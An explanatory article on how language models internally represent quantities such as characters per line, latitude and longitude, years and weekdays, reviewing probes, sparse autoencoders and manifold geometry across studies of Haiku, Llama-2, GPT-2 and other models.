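# How language models represent years, places, colours, numbers and calendar terms

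## How a language model can hold a quantity

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns from text alone, without maps, calendars or colour samples. Yet researchers who examine these networks find that the internal numbers for years fall in order, those for places are laid out roughly as on a map, and those for hues and weekdays form loops. Pictures of these arrangements make their meaning look clearer than it is. Ten points in a neat row may mean that the network has something like a number line, or they may be unrelated entries that happen to line up when viewed from one angle.

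### From tokens to activations

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and gives each one an integer. The integer selects a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, uses several units called heads, working in parallel, to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that then processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan". When the stream contains both "Michael" and "Jordan", an MLP responds by adding a vector for "plays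 basketball".

The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation. Each number that a layer computes is a neuron, and each neuron gives one axis of the activation space. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a university course page, explains that the vectors for meaningful properties mostly do not match single neurons and are not exactly perpendicular to one another. Researchers therefore use four main tools to look for quantities such as temperature or the year in directions and shapes that span many neurons.

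Suppose the prompts are sentences such as "It is 20 degrees outside". A linear probe is a regression that learns to predict the temperature from the activation x, using a weighted sum plus a constant, w·x + b. Probes are usually scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average temperature. On new data, R² is below 0 when the predictions are worse than that average (Modell, 2026, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*).

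A centroid is the average activation over many inputs that share one value, such as a hundred prompts that all name 20 degrees, some about weather and some about wine cellars. Averaging removes the differences in topic, but it also hides how scattered the individual activations are. Bassi and Tomar (2026) warn in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* that centroids can form a clean curve while the individual activations lie nowhere near it. This warning applies to most of the pictures in this field.

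Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most and ranks them by variance. If the first component accounts for 95% of the variance among ten temperature centroids, plotting the centroids along that direction alone leaves out only 5% of the variance.

The fourth tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a form whose training minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where x is the activation, the rows of D are the dictionary directions, z holds their levels (never negative), and R penalises using too many directions at once. A feature is a direction together with its level on each input. For example, "It is 20 degrees outside"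 might come out as a weather feature at level 3 plus a mild-temperature feature at level 2. The mild-temperature feature's tuning curve is its level plotted against the temperature. If it is active only between 15 and 25 degrees, it is a narrow feature.

### Directions, curves and sheets

Most work with these tools starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as the hypothesis that a layer represents a set of properties as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each property. A sentence about a cold evening would then give x = a₁·(cold) + a₂·(evening) + …, where each weight is the strength of its property. There are far more properties than dimensions, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores properties in directions that are nearly at right angles. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that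 the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on how to formulate the hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation (properties add up as directions) and linear accessibility (a weighted sum can read a property back out) as separate assumptions. Crowded directions can add up and still interfere with one another when a later layer reads one of them.

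For quantities, it matters more to distinguish the claim that each property is one-dimensional from the claim that properties add and scale. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah conceded that an earlier definition had combined the two. He thought the second claim was much deeper. If it holds, a property may take up several dimensions without much harm to the theory. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) had just developed this idea for real models, and its best-known example is the weekday ring.

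Modell writes the extended hypothesis as an equation:

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η

Here z₁ is the value of one quantity, such as the temperature, and φ₁ turns that value into a vector. The same goes for z₂ and any further quantities, and η is everything else in the activation. If z₁ runs over an interval, φ₁ traces a curve. If z₁ runs around a circle, as hours of the day do, φ₁ traces a ring. A quantity with two coordinates, such as latitude and longitude, gives a sheet. These smooth, low-dimensional shapes are usually called manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call this model an additive mixture of manifolds, and the original hypothesis is the special case in which every φ is a ray, one fixed direction at varying length. They do not claim that real networks obey the equation, and they admit that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope".

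A manifold's own dimension is easy to confuse with the number of dimensions it bends through. Temperature is one number, so its curve is one-dimensional, but that curve can bend through several dimensions, as a thread can wind through a room. Modell writes the map as φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z), where the u's are d fixed directions and each f is a function of the value z. A helix, for instance, is one-dimensional but needs three directions, with cos z along the first, sin z along the second and z along the third.

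A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so it can only return a weighted sum of the f's, plus noise. On the helix, z is one of the f's, so a probe that picks out the third direction recovers the value exactly, with an R² of 1, no matter how tightly the curve winds in the other two. A high R² therefore shows that the value rises steadily along some direction, but it doesn't show the rest of the curve's shape.

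### Counting the characters in a line

The quantity that researchers have followed furthest through a model is the number of characters since the last line break. Source code, e-mail archives and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the break, a model has to keep count of the characters, although tokens come without any label for their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. In their main example, the text is 50 characters wide and the current line, which ends "also called", has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the correct next token is a line break. In a companion prompt, the atomic number in the text is 50 instead of 13, so the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

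The team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. Taken alone, the probe result would suggest that Haiku represents the count as a position along a straight line.

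The team computed a centroid for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. The centroids follow a twisting curve rather than a straight line. It took six components to reach 95% of the variance, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. Ten features from a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE, cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active together, and the ranges widen as the count grows. This kind of coverage is called tiling. The team could closely rebuild the path of all 150 centroids from those ten features alone, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Bhalla and colleagues, however, find that SAEs often split manifolds much less neatly.

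A curve helps partly because, in six dimensions, it can keep neighbouring counts apart at roughly equal vector lengths. On a straight ray, 150 counts need either enormous vectors at the far end or tiny gaps between neighbours, and the network's rescaling of its vectors makes this worse. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions, far more than necessary. The drawback of the curve is a ripple, in which the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, goes negative, and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues got the same ripple from a toy calculation with no language in it, by taking 150 points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and keeping the best five-dimensional approximation.

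The bend also lets the model compare the character count with the line width. Haiku represents the width on a second curve, at the line-break tokens. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i, and the match is strongest just before the line runs out. If the two numbers lay on straight lines, a head could only multiply them, and the product would grow steadily with no natural threshold. Several heads with different offsets together give the number of characters remaining. Late in the network, this number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

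Interventions support this account. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace hurt Haiku's predictions badly only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the centroid for the true count with the centroid for another changed whether the model broke the line. Adding text to the prompt could also throw off the count. The string "@@" marks a position in files that list code changes, and when it was inserted into the aluminum prompt, the counting heads attended to it and the predicted break was disrupted.

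Haiku's weights are not public, so others have looked for the same thing in open-weight models. The broadest attempt is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). With text at a width of 150, probes for the count peaked at an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The centroids formed smooth, ordered curves in the three stronger models and a ragged one in GPT-2. In Llama and Gemma, the most position-sensitive features peaked at counts across nearly the whole line. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, against 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size does not explain the gap. T-Tech suspects the training text is the cause. The probe results are correlational, and the signal peaked at layer 3 or later in every model, whereas in Haiku it appears almost immediately.

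Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added the missing intervention for Llama-3.1-8B. They too found a helix at layer 5, with 96.8% of the variance among centroids in three components. Erasing those components sharply increased the error in the position of line breaks, while erasing three random directions did almost nothing, so the model needs the helix to place line breaks accurately. Averaging makes the helix look cleaner than it is, since an ideal helix fitted to individual tokens captured only 69% of the variance. Transplanting a cleaner helix from a retrained copy of the model barely improved its counting, reducing the average error from 13.5 characters to 12.9.

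*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in tasks other than line breaking. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote sentences of a fixed number of words and continued strings of a fixed length, while three of its attention heads tracked how much was left. In the string task, the target length and the current position lie on two curves that match where the values agree. This is much like the arrangement in Haiku, including the ripple in the curves.

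Bassi and Tomar looked for curves in how two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of written numbers. For table columns and bracket depth, one component held more than 90% of the variance among centroids. The bracket result is weaker evidence of order than it seems, because in Gemma-2-2B the centroids for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction and depth 0 stands apart. A single outlier can produce such a figure without any order among the rest. The result for number size is more informative. Probes could read number size moderately well, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69, but its centroids spread over four or five components in no clear order. Years, places and colours could resemble either the character count or number size.

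### Six properties that can come apart

"The model represents temperature" can mean any of the following:

1. Linearly readable: a weighted sum of the activation gives the value, on prompts outside the probe's training set too.
2. Ordered along a curve: neighbouring values have neighbouring activations, from one end to the other or around a ring.
3. Faithful to distance: the further apart two values are, the further apart their activations, in proportion.
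4. Occupied between named values: inputs that mean something in between land on the curve in between.
5. Tiled: many narrow features cover the curve, each responding to its own stretch.
6. Used in computation: moving the activation along the curve changes the output to match.

An invented model with ten temperatures (0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 degrees) shows how a representation can have one of these properties without the next. In the first version, the model represents each temperature as a vector of length 1 at right angles to the other nine. A probe with weight 0 on the first direction, 10 on the second, and so on up to 90 on the last reads every temperature exactly. But every two points are √2 apart, so 10 is no closer to 20 than to 90, and the points don't form a curve. If 50 is left out of the probe's training, the probe can't learn to read it, because the other temperatures give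 no information about the weight for 50's direction.

The ten points could instead lie on one turn of a helix with radius 1, each a tenth of a turn further round and 0.01 higher than the last. The temperature can still be read from the height, and the points stay in order along the curve. In a straight line, however, the point for 0 is about 0.62 from both the point for 10 and the point for 90. Distances along the curve are proportional to the differences in temperature, so whether the third property holds depends on which distance is used.

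Even if the helix were straightened into a line with equal steps, so that both ways of measuring distance agreed, the model might not represent the values between the plotted points. A prompt about 35 degrees may produce an activation exactly at the point for 30, or somewhere off the line. In either case, the segment between 30 and 40 would be only a feature of the drawing. Olah proposed a similar test for weekdays, which checks whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

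Even if 35 does land halfway, an SAE could describe the whole line with one feature whose level climbs steadily from 0 to 90, so no features would tile it. If the line bends and five narrow features divide it between them, the model might still recommend a coat after a researcher moves the activation from 10 degrees to 80, because the later layers could read the temperature from another token. The sixth property also doesn't require the earlier ones. With the ten separate directions of the first version, later layers could look up the right advice for each temperature, and the model would make full use of its representation without a curve in it.

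## Reading latitude, longitude and dates with a linear probe

Places and dated events are a good test of linear readability because each has an exact coordinate or year, and there are tens of thousands of names to try. The name "Caspian Sea" contains no latitude, so if a probe can read one from the activation, it seems the model must have supplied it.

### Scoring a probe on unseen names

Researchers fit a probe on most of the names and score it on the rest, because a probe has so many weights. An activation in Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 coordinates, so a probe for latitude has 4,096 weights. With only a thousand towns to fit, it could match any thousand numbers exactly, even numbers unrelated to location. Researchers usually also penalise large weights, which makes the probe a ridge regression. The fit minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where the rows of A are the activations,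 Y holds the true coordinates, W holds the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The held-out R² is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the average. Suppose four test towns lie at latitudes 10, 20, 40 and 50. Their average is 30, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,000. A probe that predicts 14, 22, 35 and 47 has squared errors of 16, 4, 25 and 9, so its R² is 1 − 54/1,000, or about 0.95. A cruder probe predicts 15 for both southern towns and 45 for both northern ones. Each prediction is off by 5 degrees, and R² is still 0.90, although the predictions don't show which town in either pair lies further north.

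### Six lists of names

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) established this line of work. Gurnee and Tegmark built three lists of places and three of dated things, ran every name through Llama-2 and Pythia models, and trained ridge probes on the residual stream at the name's last token. The world places include cities, lakes and buildings, each with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years. The New York list comes from city records and includes schools, churches and public housing. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines ran in the *New York Times* from 2010 to 2020. The table gives the held-out R² 60% of the way through the layers.

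| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
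| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They also rose with model size. The Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse than Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens rather than two trillion. Scores were lowest for New York places, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because few people write about a particular school or bridge. But the largest model's relative lead there made them think that bigger models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

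The nonlinear probes replaced the weighted sum with a small network of 256 neurons. Across the three Llama-2 sizes and six datasets, the largest improvement in score was 0.02, and half of the eighteen scores fell. A weighted sum therefore reads the coordinates about as well as a more flexible probe does. As with the helix, this doesn't mean the underlying sheet is flat. However, when *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) probed positions within a city, the linear probe's distance errors were about four times those of a nonlinear one.

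A probe with thousands of weights may also compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by fitting probes to only the largest principal components of the activations. The probes needed few components to put the names roughly in order, but many more to give accurate coordinates. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used no regression in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector, subtracted the vectors of some early presidential speeches from those of some late ones, and ranked the speeches along the resulting direction. The ranking was fairly accurate, so at least some of the ordering is in the vectors before any probe is fitted.

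### Withholding a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a sharper objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Chile", all at right angles like the ten temperatures in the earlier example. A probe could give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude and so place every town at the centre of its country. The model would then represent only which country each town is in, and the geography would come from the labels used to train the probe.

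They tested this by withholding a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year from the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position does, so lower is better and a random guess scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, withholding the country raised the error on world places from 0.071 to 0.164, and withholding the state raised the error on US places from 0.121 to 0.188. In New York, the error for a withheld borough was 0.433, only a little better than chance. The error rose much less for dates. For historical figures, withholding their century raised it from 0.115 to just 0.119.

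If the model only had a separate direction for each country, the probe could not place a country missing from its training data, so the world result counts against the simplest version of the objection. On the plotted maps, withheld countries tended to appear in the right direction from the centre but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model could have directions for broader regions that cross borders, such as the whole of the Andes. They also withheld entire kinds of entity, for example by training a probe without natural landmarks and then testing it on them. The error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model largely uses the same directions for the locations of cities, lakes and buildings.

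### From a readable coordinate to a map

To get from these scores to a map that the model consults, four things have to be true:

1. A weighted sum of the activations predicts the coordinates of unseen places.
2. Simple statistics of text, such as the letters in a name or the words that occur near it, don't predict them equally well.
3. The prediction reflects position, beyond membership of a country or a century.
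4. The model draws on this information when it produces text.

Gurnee and Tegmark's scores establish the first. However, Gurnee and Tegmark did not compare them with scores from simpler text statistics, so it is hard to say how impressive an R² of 0.9 is.

### What letters and neighbouring words already predict

The simplest comparison uses only spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted the two- to four-letter sequences in each of Gurnee and Tegmark's names and trained regressions on the counts, without any language model. The regressions reached an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.60 for historical figures. Place names can contain clues to their location. Some include their own state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and New York names often contain a borough or a number. For songs, films and books, the R² was only 0.16, perhaps because no creator appears in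 both the training and the test data.

Garg takes the spelling score as a floor and measures how much of the gap between it and 1 the probe covers. For world places in Llama-2-70B, this is (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77%, so the probe recovers most of what spelling leaves unexplained. For New York, spelling alone scores 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Llama-2-70B's score of 0.36 is inside that interval and Llama-2-7B's 0.22 is below it, so these scores are not evidence that either model has a map of the city.

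In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained ridge probes on word vectors from two older methods, GloVe and Word2Vec. These methods give each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, whatever sentence it appears in, based on the words that tend to appear around it in a large body of text. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, probes on the vectors of 100 cities reached an R² of 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude with GloVe, and 0.66 and 0.87 with Word2Vec. For the birth years of 194 historical figures, R² was 0.48 with GloVe and 0.52 with Word2Vec. The average errors were around 350 years, small enough to tell antiquity from the modern era but not much more. The city scores come from only about 20 test cities, although other random splits gave similar averages.

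Barenholtz also found that the vectors of warm cities are closer to those of "dengue" and "coconut", while the vectors of cold cities are closer to those of "chemist" and "skiing". He then ran ablations, which remove part of a representation to see what depends on it. He found the 20 directions along which the GloVe vectors of 68 country names vary most, deleted those directions from every city vector and refitted the probe. The R² for latitude fell by 0.41, far more than after deleting 20 random directions. Deleting the directions of six word groups, including climate, regions and economics, lowered the R² from 0.71 to 0.27, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by only 0.05.

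He has since revised the paper, dropped the small city sample and repeated the tests on the names that Gurnee and Tegmark released. Word vectors did worse on this larger sample. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² for world places of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with a related method, fastText, against 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. For year of death, the word vectors scored between 0.42 and 0.57, against 0.79 for Llama-2-7B. The effect of the country names also shrank. Removing their directions now lowers the R² for latitude by about 0.10, from 0.47, while removing directions taken from comparable random words lowers it by 0.03. Country names still matter more than other words, but most of the signal remains without them, whereas the results in the first version had suggested that they carried most of it.

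Averaged word vectors represent places poorly, however. The vector for "Dallas County" blends a Texan city with a common noun. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article and so keeps places with similar names apart. These vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates, about level with Pythia-2.8B, and 0.80 for year of death, about level with Llama-2-7B. The comparison favours the article vectors, since a language model must identify the place from its name alone. It still shows that word associations can produce most of a high probe score once the place is identified.

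Llama-2-7B still does better than the article vectors on places. On the same items, its R² is 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, and its median error is 758 km, against 2,448 km for the article vectors. A difference of 0.1 in R² therefore corresponds here to a threefold difference in median error. Most of the model's advantage comes from processing the name in context, since averaging the vectors it assigns to the name's tokens at its input doesn't match its accuracy.

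### Countries first, positions second

Much of the lead comes from putting places in the right country. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor given only the country of each place, or the century of each death, would score between 0.96 and 1.00. Like the crude probe with the four towns, it would miss the differences within each group, but these errors barely lower R² at world scale. Within single countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B correlate with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. Within single centuries, the correlation for year of death is 0.12.

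The activations contain finer detail than these low figures suggest. When Barenholtz removed everything in them that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the overall R² fell to almost nothing, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. A probe fitted to the whole world uses its weights mainly to separate countries, so it misses some of the ordering inside them. There was no such improvement for years within a century. Gurnee and Tegmark's US probes also suggest some order within a country, although they may mainly separate states, as the world probe separates countries. Many of the location features that Modell extracted from Llama-2-7B respond mainly to particular states.

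Withholding a whole continent is a harsher test than withholding a country, and Barenholtz's probes failed it with every representation he tried. When he left the Americas out of the training data, the median longitude error there was about 150 degrees for Llama-2-7B, compared with 8 degrees when he split the places at random. If the model's map were flat and evenly scaled, a probe trained on the other continents should extend to the missing one. The failure is evidence against such a map, but the map could still be curved, because a plane fitted to one part of a curved surface does not fit the rest.

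The evidence still supports an arrangement that is reliable at the scale of countries and centuries, with some order at finer scales. It could be a smooth sheet or a nested set of regions with rough positions inside them. Gurnee and Tegmark lean towards a mesh, conjecturing that the model describes each place as a combination of nearby reference points, first on a coarse grid and then on finer ones. A linear probe would read a mesh and a smooth sheet almost equally well.

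### Smaller areas and less documented places

Networks can represent a city precisely if doing so helps with their training task. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout from the features for Manhattan's street intersections predicts the latitude and longitude of unseen intersections with an R² of 0.988. An untrained network of the same design gives about 0.5, so a score near that would have meant little here too.

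More recent general language models still seem to contain little geographic information at this scale. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B locations in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions of the surroundings. Before training on the task, two of the models produced worse descriptions than ones drawn at random from the training set, and Gemma's were only slightly better. After training, coordinates written as text worked best for places in the training data, while a continuous vector, in which nearby places get similar numbers, worked better in parts of the city that the training had left out. This test goes from coordinates to words, the reverse of probing a name, so it doesn't show what a probe would find.

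Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to 100 French towns and tested them on 900 others, using Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Accuracy tended to rise with model size up to 32 billion parameters. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision lowered accuracy so much that compressed models with 70 billion parameters or more did no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion. Adding a question to the town's name also improved accuracy a great deal, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that asking for the location made almost no difference. Decoupes and Guille probed the final layer rather than one just past the middle, which may explain the disagreement.

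They also asked the models for coordinates directly. Some Mistral and Llama models had trouble writing negative longitudes, so their answers put towns in Brittany, which are west of the Greenwich meridian, to the east of it. A missing minus sign is weak evidence about the location the activation encodes, so probes and written answers can give different results for the same model.

Accuracy also varies between regions. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) trained probes on models of many sizes, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal between countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Pythia-1B did poorly in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors were somewhat smaller for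 countries whose names appear more often in the Pythia training data, but the population of a place made no difference. A single R² for the whole world doesn't show these regional differences.

More recent tests of models' written answers find similar gaps. In *GPSBench* (2026), accuracy at matching places with coordinates was 14.7% for North America and 2.6% for South Asia. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) reports consistently worse results for the Global South, with one outlier. GPT-4.1 scored high on South Asia, mostly because of hiking trails in Bhutan.

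### Space neurons and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses what the probes read, by searching for single neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons track location or date fairly well across cities, landmarks, songs and books. Unlike the probes, the neurons were not trained to predict coordinates or dates, so they are better evidence that the direction matters to the network.

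The clearest intervention was on a time neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose activity has a 0.77 correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompt gave a famous title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so the next token determined the decade. Fixing the neuron's activity at different levels changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. This is direct evidence that the neuron affects the dates the model predicts, though the test covered only three titles and one digit of the year.

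When one space neuron in Llama-2 was set to zero, the model's next-token predictions on Wikipedia passages worsened most for climate codes and temperatures. With another neuron set to zero, five of the ten worst cases called for the word "Europe", as in "the highest mountain in Europe". The passages came from a sample chosen to include articles on places and entertainment, so geographic examples were likely to turn up. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing the spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, affected both next-word prediction and a task that depends on geography. These models therefore make some use of location information. However, setting a neuron for "Europe" to zero would cause the prediction errors seen in Llama-2 whether or not the model also had a continuous scale of longitude.

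## Why the line of years is curved

If a linear probe predicts release dates well, the date rises along a direction in the activations. The activations may also change with the date in other directions, and then the years lie on a curve. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) uses a ratio called tortuosity to measure how much such a curve bends. The paper uses prompts about ten time horizons, from one day to 500 years, and fits a smooth curve through the ten centroids in order. Tortuosity is the length of that curve divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so it is 1 for a straight line and higher for a curve that bends. It is undefined for a closed ring, whose ends coincide, and noise in the centroids can inflate it by making the path zigzag.

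### Reading a decade from a line and from a curve

Suppose a model represents the year z at the point c + zu, on a straight line. A linear probe with weights w and bias b then computes w·(c + zu) + b, which equals a constant plus (w·u)z. As the year increases, this sum can only rise, fall or stay flat. A threshold on it can separate the years before 1960 from the years after, but cannot pick out the 1960s, because the sum would have to be high in that decade and low on both sides of it.

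A bend solves this problem. Let z be the number of decades since the start of 1965, so that the 1960s run from −0.5 to 0.5, and let φ(z) = (z, z²). The years now lie on a parabola. A probe with weights 0 and −1 and a constant of 0.25 computes 0.25 − z², which is positive only in the 1960s:

| Start of | z | z² | 0.25 − z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | −2 | 4 | −3.75 |
| 1958 | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.24 |
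| 1962 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1968 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1972 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.24 |
| 1985 | 2 | 4 | −3.75 |

The same curve works for any other decade. For the 1970s, the sum is −0.75 + 2z − z². But a weighted sum of z and z² changes sign at most twice, so it cannot be positive in both the 1960s and the 1980s and negative in all other decades. A sum with that pattern would need further directions for higher powers of z.

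*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives the general version for vectors of length 1. If later layers only need z itself, an arc in two dimensions is enough, because z can increase along one dimension while the other keeps the length at 1. To make every polynomial in z up to degree p readable, the path needs p + 2 dimensions. The number of dimensions matters more than tortuosity. The parabola between 1945 and 1985 has a tortuosity of about 2.3, and a tightly wound helix could reach 50 but would still provide only three functions of the year.

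Each part of a layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so Modell and colleagues think it a sensible working hypothesis that networks arrange their representations to let weighted sums read off many functions. This explains why a curve would be useful, but it doesn't show that the curve forms because it is useful. A few neurons in the next MLP could also turn a straight line of years into a value that peaks in the 1960s, so the curve saves some computation but doesn't make anything newly possible.

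A straight line is also enough when the model only has to choose between decades. The model can score each decade as 2kz − k², where z is the date and k is the centre of the decade, both measured in decades from the start of 1965. At the start of 1968, z is 0.3, so the 1960s (k = 0) score 0, the 1970s score −0.4 and the 1950s score −1.6. The 1960s correctly get the highest score. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) illustrates this with three classes in a row that linear probes can separate even though the probes' weight vectors all lie along one line. A language model picks its next token by comparing scores in this way, so it could write the right decade without any curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive rippled curves of years from how often words occur together, without considering what later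 layers need.

### The years in GPT-2

The best-known curve of years comes from GPT-2 small. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, along with the weekday ring. They weren't looking for years in particular. They sorted the roughly 25,000 features of a layer 7 SAE into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. If an SAE uses many features to cover one curve, those features should point in similar directions and end up in the same cluster. For each cluster, the team rebuilt the activations from its features alone and plotted the result with PCA. They inspected about 500 clusters by hand, and the most interesting ones held the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

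In the years cluster, the first component mostly reflects how strongly the cluster is active, and the years run in order around part of a circle in the next components. Someone looking through hundreds of plots may see shapes that aren't there, but Engels and colleagues also scored the clusters automatically. One score is low if some rotation splits the points into two statistically independent coordinates. The other is high if many points sit near zero along some direction, as they would if the cluster only combined categories that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Ranked on both scores, the years cluster came 15th out of 1,000. A similar search in Mistral 7B found weekdays and months but no years, possibly in part because Mistral splits a year into separate digits.

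Modell and colleagues found that the activations for years form a single open curve that bends through three dimensions, once rescaled to length 1 to remove differences in strength. Engels and colleagues had called the arrangement of the same activations circular, although there is no reason for 1999 to lie next to 1900. To test whether the years lie in order along the curve, Modell and colleagues joined each point to its ten nearest neighbours, measured the shortest route through this network from the average point for 1900 to each point, and compared the route lengths with the years. The Spearman rank correlation was over 0.99 and the Kendall correlation was 0.97.

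Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.97 means that about 98.5% of pairs were right. If GPT-2 had the ten decades in order but the years within each decade at random, the figure would be about 0.91. The result is therefore evidence that the years are also in order within decades, but not that the line is curved, since points on a straight line would pass the same test. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that in their method, one false link between two distant stretches of a curve creates a shortcut and can badly distort the distances. The curve also comes from activations that the SAE had already filtered, so the unfiltered ones may not follow it as closely.

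### Written years and recalled dates

GPT-2's curve describes years written in the text. The model can look up a vector for the token "1934", but the title "Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no date, so a model has to recall from training that the song came out in 1975. Recalled dates may not lie on the same curve, or on any curve.

A written year is also an ordinary number. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years, covering every year from 1525 to 2524, and trained linear probes to predict several kinds of distance between them. Through the early layers of the Qwen models, the probes got better at predicting the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. In deeper layers, they got worse at this and did better at predicting a distance based on how far each year lies from 2025. In the deeper layers of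 the larger Llama models, the probes predicted both distances about equally well. Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference point in advance, so the probes don't show exactly where each model puts the present. The way a year is written can also matter, since some SAE features follow its last digit.

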